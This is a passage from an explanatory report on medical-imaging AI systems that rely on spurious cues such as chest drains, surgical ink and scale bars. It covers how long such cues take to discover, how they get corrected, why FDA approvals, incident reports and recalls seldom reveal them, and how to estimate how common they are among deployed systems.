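| Rulers, Stanford skin cancer model | Research model | February 2017 | Later in 2017 | Under a year |
| Surgical ink, Moleanalyzer-pro | Market-approved device | 2017 to January 2019 | 14 August 2019 | 7 months to 2.6 years |
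| Scale bars, Moleanalyzer-pro | Market-approved device | 2017 to January 2019 | 16 January 2021 | 2 to 4 years |
| Border filling, aeroplane classifier | Research model | 2015 | 2019 | About 4 years |
| Skin texture, ModelDerm 2018 | Research model | 2018 | 2023 | About 5 years |
| Ground around vehicles, MSTAR | Public benchmark | Late 1990s | 2004 | About 5 to 8 years |
| Copyright tag, PASCAL VOC 2007 | Public benchmark | 2007 | 2015 | About 8 years |
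| Location, two tropical carbon maps (suspected only) | Public maps | 2011 and 2012 | 2020 | 8 to 9 years |
| Hospital, The Cancer Genome Atlas | Public benchmark | From 2006 | 2021 at the latest | Up to 15 years |

Only the first row has exact start and end dates. Where the table gives just a year, the interval could be off by most of a year in either direction. The Cancer Genome Atlas has the vaguest dates. The project began in 2006 and added slides for years afterwards, so many slides had been public for much less than 15 years when Howard's team measured the hospital signature. Other researchers had already reported that image compression could confound results on the same slides.

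Moleanalyzer-pro is the only system in the table that counts as deployed. The table omits the two phone apps that DeGrave's team audited because their release dates are unconfirmed.

The two Moleanalyzer-pro rows also show that finding one cue doesn't mean others will be found quickly. The same research group took another 17 months to report the scale bars, and by then the network had probably changed. Developers can update a product several times a year, and strictly the interval should be measured anew for each version. Haenssle and colleagues tested the version on the market in June 2019. If the scale-bar study used that version, the interval would be about a year and a half.

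### Why the average misleads

The intervals in the table average four or five years, depending on how one treats the vague dates. This average is not a reliable estimate of how long it typically takes to discover a cue.

The biggest problem is that the table includes only systems whose reliance on a spurious cue has been reported. An unreported cue has no discovery date, so it can't contribute an interval, however long a system has relied on it. If half of all cues stayed hidden for 30 years, the table would look much the same.

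Recent releases contribute mostly short intervals between release and discovery. A classifier released in January 2025 can appear in a table compiled at the end of 2026 only if somebody found its cue within two years. If the cue takes ten years to find, the classifier will be missing from any table compiled before 2035.

Researchers also examine popular systems sooner. Ronald Summers, a senior investigator on the NIH dataset, told AuntMinnie that many researchers start working on a large dataset as soon as it becomes public. With so many people looking at the same X-rays, a radiologist was likely to notice the drains early. A product with few customers and private training data gets far less scrutiny and may never appear in the table.

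These three effects all make discovery look faster than it is. The available methods could have the opposite effect. The mapping technique that exposed PASCAL VOC's copyright tag was new in 2015, so part of that eight-year interval passed before the tool existed. A similar tag in a dataset released today might be found sooner.

### Counting the systems without a finding

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they study survival. Some patients are still alive when a study ends, so the researchers know only a minimum survival time for each of them. Such an observation is *right-censored*. A classifier released six years ago with no reported spurious cue is right-censored at six years.

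Leaving out the censored cases makes survival look too short, and treating them as if the event will never happen makes it look too long. The *Kaplan-Meier estimate*, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses each case for as long as it was under observation. In symbols, the estimated share of systems with no report by time *t* is

S(t) = Π (1 − d_i / n_i),

where the product runs over every time up to *t* at which a report appeared. At each such time, *d_i* is the number of systems that received their first report, and *n_i* is the number that had been out for at least that long and had no earlier report.

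Suppose there are eight hypothetical systems. Reports that three of them rely on a spurious cue came 1, 3 and 5 years after release. The other five came out 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9 years ago and have no such report so far.

| Time since release | Systems still in the count | First reports | Share without a report at this step | Estimated share without a report so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
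| 3 years | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 72.9% |
| 5 years | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 54.7% |

Six systems remain in the count at three years. Of the others, one already has a report, and one has been out for only two years and so provides no data on the third. The estimate for three years is 7/8 × 5/6 = 72.9%. At five years, the count also excludes the system released four years ago.

The three known intervals average three years. But the Kaplan-Meier estimate is that 54.7% of systems still have no report after five years, and it stays at that level until the data end in the ninth year. The median time to discovery is therefore longer than nine years, if the estimate ever reaches 50%.

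The method cannot distinguish a system with no shortcuts from one with a shortcut that nobody has looked for, so the 54.7% is not the share of systems free of shortcuts. The method also assumes that systems with short records are otherwise like those with long ones. That would be wrong if, for example, better tools now let auditors find cues faster in new systems than they did in old ones.

Unlike patients in a trial, who have regular check-ups, a classifier may not have been tested since its release. Nine years without a report of a spurious cue is nearly worthless as evidence if nobody has looked for one, so it might be better to measure time in independent audits rather than years.

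The method can't give a valid estimate from the table of real cases, because all eleven have a report. The estimated share of systems with no reported cue would fall to zero by the fifteenth year, implying that researchers eventually find a cue in every system. A proper estimate needs a list of systems drawn up without regard to whether anyone has found a cue, such as all the AI devices that the FDA authorised in a given year. It also needs a record of which systems had been tested and when any cue was first reported.

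### From discovery to correction

A public report doesn't remove the cue. A dataset's distributor can correct it by deleting the affected images or labelling them, so that users can account for the cue. A product's maker can retrain the model or change how it processes images, but only a repeat of the original test would show that this had worked. (A recall is a separate event, which depends on the maker and the regulator.)

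By that standard, the correction of ChestX-ray14 is right-censored. Pedersen and colleagues were still using the dataset in August 2026, more than eight and a half years after the blog post, and had to get their drain labels from elsewhere. Some time after the release, the dataset's creators issued an official training and test split to make scores comparable, but they left the drains unlabelled in both parts.

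Other researchers have done some of the labelling. In November 2022, almost five years after the post, *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues) shared annotations for a subset of the pneumothorax images with drains. For another set, NEATX, non-experts hand-labelled 3,709 of the dataset's 5,302 pneumothorax X-rays.

For the much larger group without a pneumothorax, Pedersen's team relied on software trained on NEATX to identify drains. The software labeled 46% of the test X-rays as having drains, which seems far too high even for a hospital with many very sick patients. It may have counted other tubes as drains, as well as missing some real ones.

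Even good labels help only people who know they need them. *In the Picture* (2025) points out that reviews of medical imaging datasets are not updated after publication, so they miss shortcuts found later. It proposes a "living review" that people can keep adding to. This would at least put the warnings in one place. Someone who downloads ChestX-ray14 today may never come across a warning in a 2017 blog post.

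MSTAR has gone uncorrected for much longer. Schumacher's team warned about the shared ground in 2004, and Shaya describes the dataset as the main benchmark for more than 25 years. Researchers have proposed several remedies, such as cutting the vehicles out of their background before training or pasting in different ground. Others collected a replacement, ATRNet-STAR, but a model can still identify the vehicle from the ground in its standard test. Shaya recommends that papers report two more scores alongside the usual accuracy, one with only the background visible and one with only the vehicle. Any team could do this now without new data.

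In other cases, the report included a remedy. Howard's team published its findings on The Cancer Genome Atlas with a proposal to keep each hospital's slides together when dividing the data into training and test sets. This makes test results more reliable, but it doesn't remove the cues from the slides, and each new team has to choose to do it. The aeroplane cue was easier to deal with because the developers could pad the images differently.

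It is unclear whether anyone has corrected Moleanalyzer-pro. The immediate result of both studies was advice to doctors, first to keep ink out of the images and then to avoid scale bars. That is sensible, but it leaves clinics to work around the problem. FotoFinder seems to have trained the network on more images between the two studies, but the second study did not repeat the ink test, so it can't show whether the extra training made the network less sensitive to ink.

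FotoFinder has since added a heat map to the online version of the software. According to FotoFinder's *Moleanalyzer pro*, the map helps doctors see whether artefacts may have influenced the score, which could prompt them to clean the skin and take another picture. But the map doesn't stop the ink from raising the score, and such maps aren't always reliable.

The Heidelberg group behind both studies has continued to test how stable such networks are. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues ran a certified commercial network on sequential images of the same lesions. This method can reveal scores that change for no good reason, but not whether a particular mark caused the change. The most useful test would be to run the current version of Moleanalyzer-pro on the original pictures of 130 lesions, with and without ink and scale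 bars. If the false alarms had disappeared, the interval to correction would have an end date.

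## Why do approval and incident reporting seldom reveal these cues?

Researchers and doctors found all the cues described so far, usually by running their own tests. None were found through an approval review, an incident report or a recall. Yet for a device sold in the US, somebody could notice a shortcut in the maker's application to the FDA, in reports of faults after sale, during a recall, or in hospitals' own checks.

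### What approval documents disclose

When the FDA clears a device, it usually publishes a summary of the evidence. Researchers read the summaries for 691 AI devices cleared between September 1995 and July 2023, about three-quarters of them for radiology, and recorded what was missing.

| Information | Summaries without it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 46.7% |
| Training sample size | 53.3% |
| Specificity | 78.0% |
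| Sensitivity | 76.0% |
| Number of sites that supplied data | 81.6% |
| Patients' demographic characteristics | 95.5% |

A reader can't look for a shortcut without knowing where the images came from, and even a full list of sites might not be enough. Zech trained one pneumonia network on X-rays from two named sources, but nearly all the pneumonia cases came from one of them. A reader would learn this only from a count of cases at each source.

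Sixty of the 691 summaries described a check for bias between groups of patients, most often by sex or age, and in one case by skin tone. The groupings that the researchers listed all describe the patient, not the scanner, the hospital or a treatment device such as a chest drain. Such checks have become more common, rising from 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% of later ones. The summaries may omit evidence that the FDA's own reviewers received, so a check that is missing from the public document may still have been done.

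Nearly all these devices were cleared through the 510(k) route, which relies on comparison with an older product. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) points out that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of such comparisons. A shortcut could pass down the chain too. If two makers test on X-rays in which most collapsed lungs already have a drain, both products can score well by detecting drains, and the newer one will look equivalent to the older.

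Trials that follow patients would be a better safeguard, but few exist. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found registered trials for 34, and only three of these measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Radiology had three registered trials for 1,059 devices. The search relied on links in the FDA's documents, so it would have missed trials that aren't in those documents.

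A trial of patient outcomes could show that a device does harm, for example by delaying treatment for collapsed lungs that have no drain. It would not identify the device's reliance on drains as the cause unless the researchers also compared patients with and without them.

### Duties after sale

US regulations require makers, importers and hospitals to report certain events to the FDA, as Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries that may involve their device, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. They normally have 30 days, or five if the problem needs urgent action to prevent substantial harm to the public. Reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients.

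The FDA has also suggested broader monitoring. In draft guidance from 2025, it recommended that makers have a plan for tracking a device's performance after sale, according to *From Bench to Bedside*, a legal analysis of health care AI. This recommendation did not create a binding duty.

In the EU, makers must issue a *field safety notice* when they take corrective action on a device, and national regulators publish these notices. Makers must also produce periodic safety reports, according to *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* by Hardian Health, a regulatory consultancy that wants the United States to adopt the same rule. A periodic report covers many patients, so in principle it could reveal an excess of errors that no single incident would.

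None of these duties specifically requires makers to test which parts of an image a device's output depends on, so they could meet every duty without running a paired-image test.

### What the incident reports contain

The FDA collects incident reports in a public database called MAUDE. The review of the 691 summaries found 489 reports there about 36 of the devices. The reports covered 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

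Babic and colleagues used a different list of devices and found 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of them: a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Neither reads medical images. (The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports. That is hard to square with its own breakdown, in which the four largest product categories contain 82%.)

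Image-reading software sold without its own hardware rarely appears in the database. Hardian Health found no incident reports or recalls for ten categories of stand-alone AI product, which cover 244 authorised devices. These include 83 that flag urgent scans, 32 that look for signs of cancer and nine that look for fractures. The true count may not be zero, because Babic and colleagues list two reports under the FDA's code for software that flags urgent scans, but two would still be very few for 83 products.

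The most plausible explanation is Hardian Health's conclusion that users and makers don't report these products' errors. The marketed chest X-ray tools in the comparisons described earlier all missed cases, so the products do make errors. Low use by hospitals seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since about 88% of 233 health system executives said in a survey cited by Healthcare Brew (2025) that their system uses AI, though the figure isn't specific to imaging.

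HeartFlow's practice shows that incident reporting could reveal these cues. The company, whose software estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans, regularly reviews its own results and reports possible missed cases to the FDA. Its product category has 137 reports and no recalls. A high number of reports may therefore reflect a careful maker, and having none is weak evidence that a product works.

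The reports that do exist often lack facts an investigator would need. In the set Babic and colleagues examined, every report omitted the location of the event, and 32% omitted the date. Without these details, nobody could check whether errors clustered at one hospital or began when it bought a new scanner. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and judged 108 to be potentially related to AI. Another 148 contained too little information to tell.

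The published reviews of incident reports describe none that names a spurious cue. The most detailed review covers 266 reports from 2015 to 2021, and *From model failure to system harm*, which cites it, notes that 16% described actual harm. Most of the 266 concerned mechanical faults that stopped a device from capturing data, and 184 involved a single mammography device. Only 25 concerned errors by the algorithm, such as an inaccurate measurement of blood flow or a wrongly predicted ovulation date. Because the reviews mostly summarise the reports in categories, the original reports could still mention a cue that the reviews don't describe.

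### Why a report could hardly name a cue

A radiologist may spot a collapsed lung that the software missed in a patient without a chest drain, and treat the patient. The miss looks ordinary because every such product misses some cases. Nothing on the screen shows that the software would have flagged the same lung if a drain had been present. And because the radiologist caught the error before it harmed the patient, the law may not require anyone to report it.

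If the radiologist also misses the collapsed lung, the hospital may discover it when the patient gets worse. Any report it then files would record a missed diagnosis, and an investigation might blame human error. Babic and colleagues describe a HeartFlow case of this kind, in which a patient with a falsely reassuring result later needed urgent treatment. The company traced the mistake to one of its analysts rather than to the software.

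Many faults in a classifier also can't be seen in any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that reports an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. That isn't necessarily a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device reports an 80% chance for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with it, and only someone who has all 100 results can tell.

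A shortcut is even harder to detect because someone must also sort the results by the right feature. In an invented example, a hospital runs X-rays of 1,000 healthy patients through a product each month, half from each of two scanners. The product wrongly flags 8% of the images from one scanner and 12% from the other. Staff see about 100 false alarms, 40 from the first scanner and 60 from the second, and no single alarm looks unusual. Even someone who counted them by scanner would want more than one month's figures, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one month out of 30.

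Babic and colleagues also imagine a skin cancer device that responds to the contrast between a mole and the skin around it, and so raises more false alarms in paler patients. To notice this, someone would have to compare patients who are alike in every medically relevant way but differ in skin tone. The US reporting system collects reports of individual events and does not provide for such comparisons.

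Where a spurious cue still accompanies the disease, a product that relies on it makes no excess errors to report. For example, a product might detect collapsed lungs by relying on the chest drains used to treat them. At a hospital where most patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, the product's misses among the few untreated patients fall within the error rate that the maker disclosed.

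Doctors who find a product unhelpful may also start ignoring it. Babic and colleagues note that people don't ordinarily consider this a reportable problem.

### What recalls record

The FDA uses "recall" for any correction or removal that a manufacturer makes because a device breaks the law. The correction may be a software fix, so a recalled product can stay on the market.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) in 182 events. Of these events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

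| Cause stated by the maker | Recall events |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 |
| Physical hazard | 14 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 |

The 109 events in the first row probably don't include any shortcuts, although a shortcut would belong there. The study of 691 devices, which has more detailed descriptions, reports 113 recalls of 40 devices and gives examples of the reasons for each device. None of the examples mentions a spurious cue. Some systems flipped images left to right, and one could open another patient's scan during a comparison. On two devices, lubricating grease caused dots or lines on head scans.

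One device's recall described "low sensitivity", which delayed diagnosis and treatment. A shortcut might cause this, but a badly chosen threshold or a simple programming error would fit the description equally well.

Incident reports don't reliably give warning of recalls either. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices. Makers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. The team searched MAUDE and safety notices published by regulators in 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, though it may have missed some matches because device names vary.

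The two studies differ on whether clinical testing prevents recalls. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). In Ren and colleagues' raw figures, makers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. But after adjusting for other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that missing information about such studies raised the recall rate by a factor of only 1.39 (interval 0.84 to 3.52), which is consistent with no effect.

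Hardware may explain part of the disagreement. Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of stand-alone software. Ren's model accounted for this difference, which Lee's adjustments left out. Ren's method also shrinks weak effects towards zero. The evidence that validation prevents recalls is therefore suggestive at best. It is weaker still as evidence about shortcuts, since most recalls seem to concern other faults.

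A maker that discovers a shortcut, such as reliance on surgical ink, may also be able to retrain its network and ship the fix as a routine update, without any recall appearing in these counts. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that the maker had not labelled as recalls. Such updates are common, and *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received a new software version.

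### Can hospitals catch the harmful cases themselves?

A hospital can stop using a product that fails without knowing why it fails. It can test the product on its own past images before buying it, a step called acceptance testing, and then keep comparing the outputs with later diagnoses. On this view, these checks will catch the errors if a shortcut causes many of them, and a shortcut that causes none at that hospital does no harm there.

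Local checks can expose a product that performs badly. The Epic Sepsis Model, which looks for signs of sepsis in patient records rather than images, was already running in more than half of US hospitals when researchers compared its alerts with hospital patients' actual diagnoses. It missed 67% of those with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of everyone admitted, as Abulibdeh and colleagues recount.

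*The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* reports a similar check, in which a Swedish screening team ran 990 CT scans through AI-Rad Companion Chest CT, made by Siemens Healthineers, and compared the results with its own readings. The software failed to detect lesions in 23 cases that the team had classed as positive or intermediate, and put six more in too low a risk category, for a sensitivity of 86%. It missed none of the lung cancers treated during the study period. All 29 of these cases counted as negative when the team later applied newer criteria.

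The clinic learned much more from the Stockholm check about how the product performed on its own patients than it would have from an approval summary. But an error count can't identify which cue a product relies on, and the count itself depended on which criteria the team used. The check was also a research pilot, so it doesn't show how often ordinary hospitals run such checks.

Acceptance tests can easily be too small to catch a shortcut. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital tests a product on 200 chest X-rays. Ten show a collapsed lung, and eight of those ten patients have a drain. A product that relied entirely on drains would find those eight and miss only the two patients without a drain, a sensitivity of 80%. That is well within the range of the nine tools in the British comparison, so the hospital could reasonably buy the product.

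Monitoring after purchase is better suited to catching a cue that changes. If a clinic replaces its scanner or its side markers and the share of patients flagged suddenly jumps, staff can notice without waiting for confirmed diagnoses. Similarly, the sepsis model's alerts more than doubled in the weeks after hospitals admitted their first COVID-19 patients. But a jump shows only that something has changed, and in that case the patients had changed too. Monitoring also does not reveal a cue that has always accompanied the disease at that hospital.

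Researchers have proposed making such checks routine. According to the medical reference service epocrates, Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest that hospitals keep a list of approved AI tools, as they do for drugs. The hospital would vet each tool against local standards and track its performance afterwards. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, Cajas Ordóñez advises buyers to ask for the registration number and main outcome of a device's trial, and to ask whom the trial excluded and whether its patients resemble their own.

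Those questions are all about the trial and its patients. To learn about shortcuts, a buyer would also have to ask which hospitals and scanners supplied the positive images, which supplied the negative ones, and how many of the positives showed signs of earlier treatment. The hospital could then choose test images in which the diagnosis isn't linked to the source of the image or to earlier treatment. In the invented example, the hospital would learn far more from 50 X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains than from another 200 X-rays picked at random.

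## What do the known cases imply about cues not yet found?

Approval reviews and incident reports rarely reveal shortcuts, so the number of known cases depends mostly on how many systems researchers have tested, and how well. Nobody has tested a random sample of deployed systems. DeGrave (2024), whose doctoral thesis *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* includes the COVID-19 and skin cancer audits, writes that researchers have caught a few medical systems relying on spurious correlations but that the extent of this behaviour "is not known".

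A list of famous cases isn't enough to estimate how often deployed AI systems rely on spurious cues, because it omits the systems that researchers checked and found sound. We also need to know how many systems researchers examined in total.

### Five skin cancer classifiers

The 2023 skin cancer audit reported on all five classifiers it examined, so its findings can be stated as a rate. All five seemed to respond to at least one doubtful feature, such as the picture's tint or the surrounding skin.

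Finding this problem in five out of five classifiers is compatible with any true share from 48% to 100%. If a share *p* of all such classifiers had the problem, the chance that five picked at random would all have it would be *p*⁵. At *p* = 48%, that chance is about 2.5%, the usual cut-off for the lower end of a 95% confidence interval.

The count is also somewhat uncertain. In the 2023 preprint, DeGrave and colleagues wrote that all five classifiers were sensitive to darker surrounding skin. The version in DeGrave's thesis omits that statement and reports that the results of extra experiments on brightness varied with the method. The evidence on pink tint is stronger, but the team says it influenced "most" of the classifiers. Smart Skin Cancer Detection, one of the two phone apps, is the least certain case because the written results don't specifically link it to any other doubtful feature.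 Without it, the count is four out of five, and the lower bound falls to 28%.

Both bounds assume a random sample, but the team picked prominent systems whose weights it could get. Some developers declined to share theirs, and ModelDerm's developers withheld the latest version because they planned to commercialise it. A developer who knows of a flaw has a reason to refuse an audit, but so does one with a valuable and well-tested product, so it's hard to say which way this biases the result.

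### External tests of 86 radiology algorithms

A much larger denominator comes from Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, a review of studies published between January 2015 and April 2021. It compared the internal and external scores of 86 algorithms, and 70 of them (81%) did worse on the external test. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* gives the full distribution as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

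| Change on the external test (scores run from 0 to 1) | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 40 |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 |

If the two scores differed only by chance, about half the algorithms would have done better on the external test. Chance can't explain why 70 of the 86 did worse, but the review doesn't show what caused the drops. None of the study characteristics that Yu and colleagues examined was associated with the size of the drop.

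A model may score lower on new images than in internal tests because it relies on a shortcut. The drop can also happen because developers often train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best internal score. That score is partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to new images.

The new hospital may also have harder cases. Suppose a model ranks obvious tumours above healthy scans 95% of the time and faint tumours 75% of the time (these numbers are invented). If the internal test has equal numbers of obvious and faint tumours, the AUC is 0.85. If 80% of the tumours at the new hospital are faint, the AUC is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.79. The AUC is 0.06 lower even though the model relies on no spurious cue, and the model would appear in the fourth row of the table.

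Easy cases can have the opposite effect. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* describes an external set of breast ultrasound images in which the reviewers found very straightforward examples. Bad labels matter too. Pedersen and colleagues found a skull X-ray labeled with lung diseases in PadChest, a public collection of chest X-rays.

A shortcut can also go undetected in an external test if the new hospital's data contain the same cue, as happened with some of the COVID-19 cues. The share of algorithms whose performance fell in external tests could therefore be higher or lower than the share that rely on a shortcut.

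Other reviews suggest that large drops are fairly uncommon. *Radiology artificial intelligence* could compare internal and external scores in 77 studies. The average fall was 6%, and 60 of the studies reported a fall of 10% or less, though the worst was 44%. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* is a meta-analysis of AI that detects macular degeneration in retinal photographs. It found similar accuracy in nine studies with external validation (sensitivity 0.91, specificity 0.94) and five without (0.90 and 0.91). But the two groups of studies tested different algorithms, so the comparison can't show that any one algorithm stayed accurate at a new hospital.

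### From known cases to a base rate

None of these studies measures the base rate directly. It's still possible to work out how the number of known cases relates to it:

known cases = number of systems × share audited × share of audited systems with a shortcut × chance that an audit finds it

Suppose researchers have audited 20 of 1,000 deployed systems and found a shortcut in five of them. Suppose also that an audit has a 60% chance of finding a shortcut if one exists. These numbers are invented.

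Suppose 20 of 1,000 deployed systems are audited, and five are found to rely on spurious cues. Dividing five by 1,000 gives a rate of 0.5%, but this assumes that none of the 980 unaudited systems relies on such cues. Dividing by the 20 audited systems gives 25%. If audits catch only 60% of the systems that rely on spurious cues, the five known cases imply about 8.3 such systems among the 20, or 42%.

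The 42% shortcut rate among audited systems would be the base rate if the auditors had chosen systems at random. If they were instead three times as likely to pick a system with a shortcut as one without, perhaps because its results had looked strange, the odds of a shortcut among audited systems need to be divided by three. Those odds are 0.42 to 0.58, or about 0.71, so the corrected odds are 0.24, which corresponds to a base rate of 19%.

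| Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval from sampling error alone |
|---|---|---|
| Known cases among all systems | 0.5% | Not meaningful |
| Known cases among audited systems | 25% | 9% to 49% |
| Corrected for missed shortcuts | 42% | 14% to 82% |
| Also corrected for the choice of systems | 19% | 5% to 60% |

The intervals in the last column are very wide, even though they leave out any uncertainty in the 60% and the factor of three. With only 20 audits, the number of shortcuts found depends heavily on luck.

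The calculation also assumes that audits never raise a false alarm, but attribution maps, at least, can highlight a cue that the model ignores. If audits wrongly reported a shortcut in 10% of the systems that had none, about 30% of the audited systems would really have one, and the base rate would be 12.5% instead of 19%.

### How good are the audits, and who gets audited?

Researchers have measured the chance of detecting a spurious cue mainly by planting cues themselves. Janizek and colleagues reported a 92% success rate for visual concept ranking, but that rate excludes two of the eight feature pairs, which concern position in the image. Counting those two as misses would lower the rate to about 69%.

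Real audits probably do worse, because the researchers knew which features to check and the pictures were simple drawings. An outsider who audits a commercial product often can't use this method, and the simpler method, which relies only on the model's answers, reached only 18%.

Developers' own checks can cover very few images. According to DeGrave, groups that built COVID-19 detectors published between one and three attribution maps each. If a cue appeared in a fifth of the images, as the copyright tag did in the horse photographs, maps of three randomly chosen images would include it only 49% of the time, and someone would still have to recognise it as a problem.

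The factor of three for the choice of systems is even harder to estimate. Researchers clearly choose some systems because they already suspect a problem. Janizek and colleagues picked a version of OpenFlamingo because worked examples in the prompt changed how its accuracy differed between skin tones, as other researchers had found with GPT-4o, a commercial model whose internals the team couldn't inspect.

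Audited systems could instead be better than average if companies with poor products were the least willing to allow an audit. In the invented example, if auditors were half as likely to examine a system with a shortcut as one without, the base rate would be 59%.

The next table keeps the same five cases out of 20 and varies only these two assumptions.

| Chance that an audit finds a shortcut | Systems chosen at random | Flawed systems 3 times as likely to be chosen | Flawed systems 10 times as likely |
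|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 63% | 33% |
| 60% | 42% | 19% | 7% |
| 90% | 28% | 11% | 4% |

The known cases are compatible with either 4% or 83% of deployed systems relying on spurious cues. A dozen more famous cases would barely narrow this range unless we also learned how the auditors chose which systems to examine and which cues they would have missed.

Automation could at least increase the share of systems that somebody audits. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used AI agents to judge what a pneumothorax classifier had learned. Software first split the classifier's internal representation into features and marked where each appeared on the X-rays. The agents then scored each feature from 0 (clear evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (a clearly spurious cue).

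The agents' instructions listed examples of spurious cues that researchers already knew about, including chest drains, wires, image borders and printed text. Cheap audits of this kind might find many more systems that rely on drains but still miss a cue that nobody has described.

### What a clean audit is worth

Some audits find no reliance on spurious cues. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture*, Badgeley's matching test found no sign of it in another team's hip fracture network, and Seah's team found no meaningful dependence on chest drains in Annalise CXR. A less reassuring example comes from Trillium Health Partners, an Ontario hospital group that was considering a third-party product to decide which chest X-rays a radiologist should read first.

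In *The Challenge Dataset*, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues tested the product on 410 of the group's own X-rays, including 20 pneumothoraces with a chest tube and 20 without. They also tested three other networks, each trained on a public collection, on the same images.

| Model | Sensitivity with a tube | Sensitivity without a tube |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party product | 60% | 60% |
| Trained on CheXpert | 75% | 65% |
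| Trained on MIMIC-CXR | 70% | 50% |
| Trained on ChestX-ray14 | 50% | 60% |

The product's sensitivity was 60% both with and without tubes, but each group had only 20 images, so the 95% interval for each figure runs from 36% to 81%. If the true sensitivity had been 80% with a tube and 50% without, a test of this size would have detected the gap only about half the time.

The last row is a useful check on the test. That network was trained on the same images as CheXNet, so it should probably also do better in patients with drains, but it did slightly worse. This is more likely because the test was too small to tell than because the network didn't rely on drains.

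The task was also a problem because the product reports whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, so it could correctly flag a patient for some other illness. The team also had no set of patients with a tube but no collapsed lung, the group that caused trouble for CheXNet.

The same audit did find that the product performed much worse on the hospital's own patients than its developer had reported, but it did not identify the cause. On 250 recent X-rays, the product's sensitivity was 75.2%, compared with the reported 95.9%, and its specificity was 82.9%, compared with 93.4%.

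Suppose that 40 of 100 products rely on a shortcut and that an audit finds 60% of shortcuts with no false alarms. It will identify 24 of the 40 and miss 16. The 60 sound products will also pass, so 16 of the 76 products that pass will have a shortcut. A clean result therefore lowers the probability that a product has a shortcut from 40% to 21%.

A second clean audit would reduce this to about 10%, but only if the two audits miss shortcuts independently. Two teams that read the same kind of attribution map will probably both miss a faint colour cast, so the second clean result would add very little evidence.

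An audit for a single cue is even less useful. Suppose drains account for a quarter of the shortcuts in these products. Even a perfect test for drains would find only 10 of the 40 flawed products. Of the 90 products that passed, 30 would rely on some other shortcut, so passing would lower the probability that a product is flawed only from 40% to 33%.

### More cues in the same system

The base rate counts each system once, however many spurious cues it relies on. But a system with one known shortcut may well have others. Winkler's team first reported that ink changed Moleanalyzer-pro's answers, and later found that scale bars did too.

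The COVID-19 networks provide more direct evidence. DeGrave's thesis repeats the marker swap on 20 randomly chosen X-rays that had side markers. In all 20, the swap changed the output more than random patches did, so the markers mattered in general and not only in the original pair of images, where the effects were large.

The team then cropped every X-ray to its central 75% to remove the markers, and trained new networks on the cropped images. These did not perform significantly better at outside hospitals than networks trained on the full images. Cropping may have removed some useful information, but most plausibly the new networks relied on other cues still in the images. If so, fixing a publicized shortcut doesn't guarantee that the rest of the system is sound.

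### Publication bias

Researchers can write a more interesting paper when they find a shortcut than when they don't. Suppose they publish all five positive results in the invented example but only a third of the 15 clean ones. Half of the ten published audits would then report a shortcut, although only a quarter of all 20 audits found one.

External tests may have the opposite bias. Developers often run these tests on their own models, and a developer whose model does badly on external data has a reason not to publish. The performance drops in Yu's review could therefore be smaller than those in unpublished work. The Radiological Society of North America's summary of the review lists potential publication bias as one of the review's limitations. It also advises caution about models that did better externally, because images may have leaked between the training and test data.

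### Counting the same model twice

Much of the X-ray evidence comes from copies of CheXNet or networks trained on the same NIH images. This overlap makes each finding about those images more reliable but adds little information about other systems.

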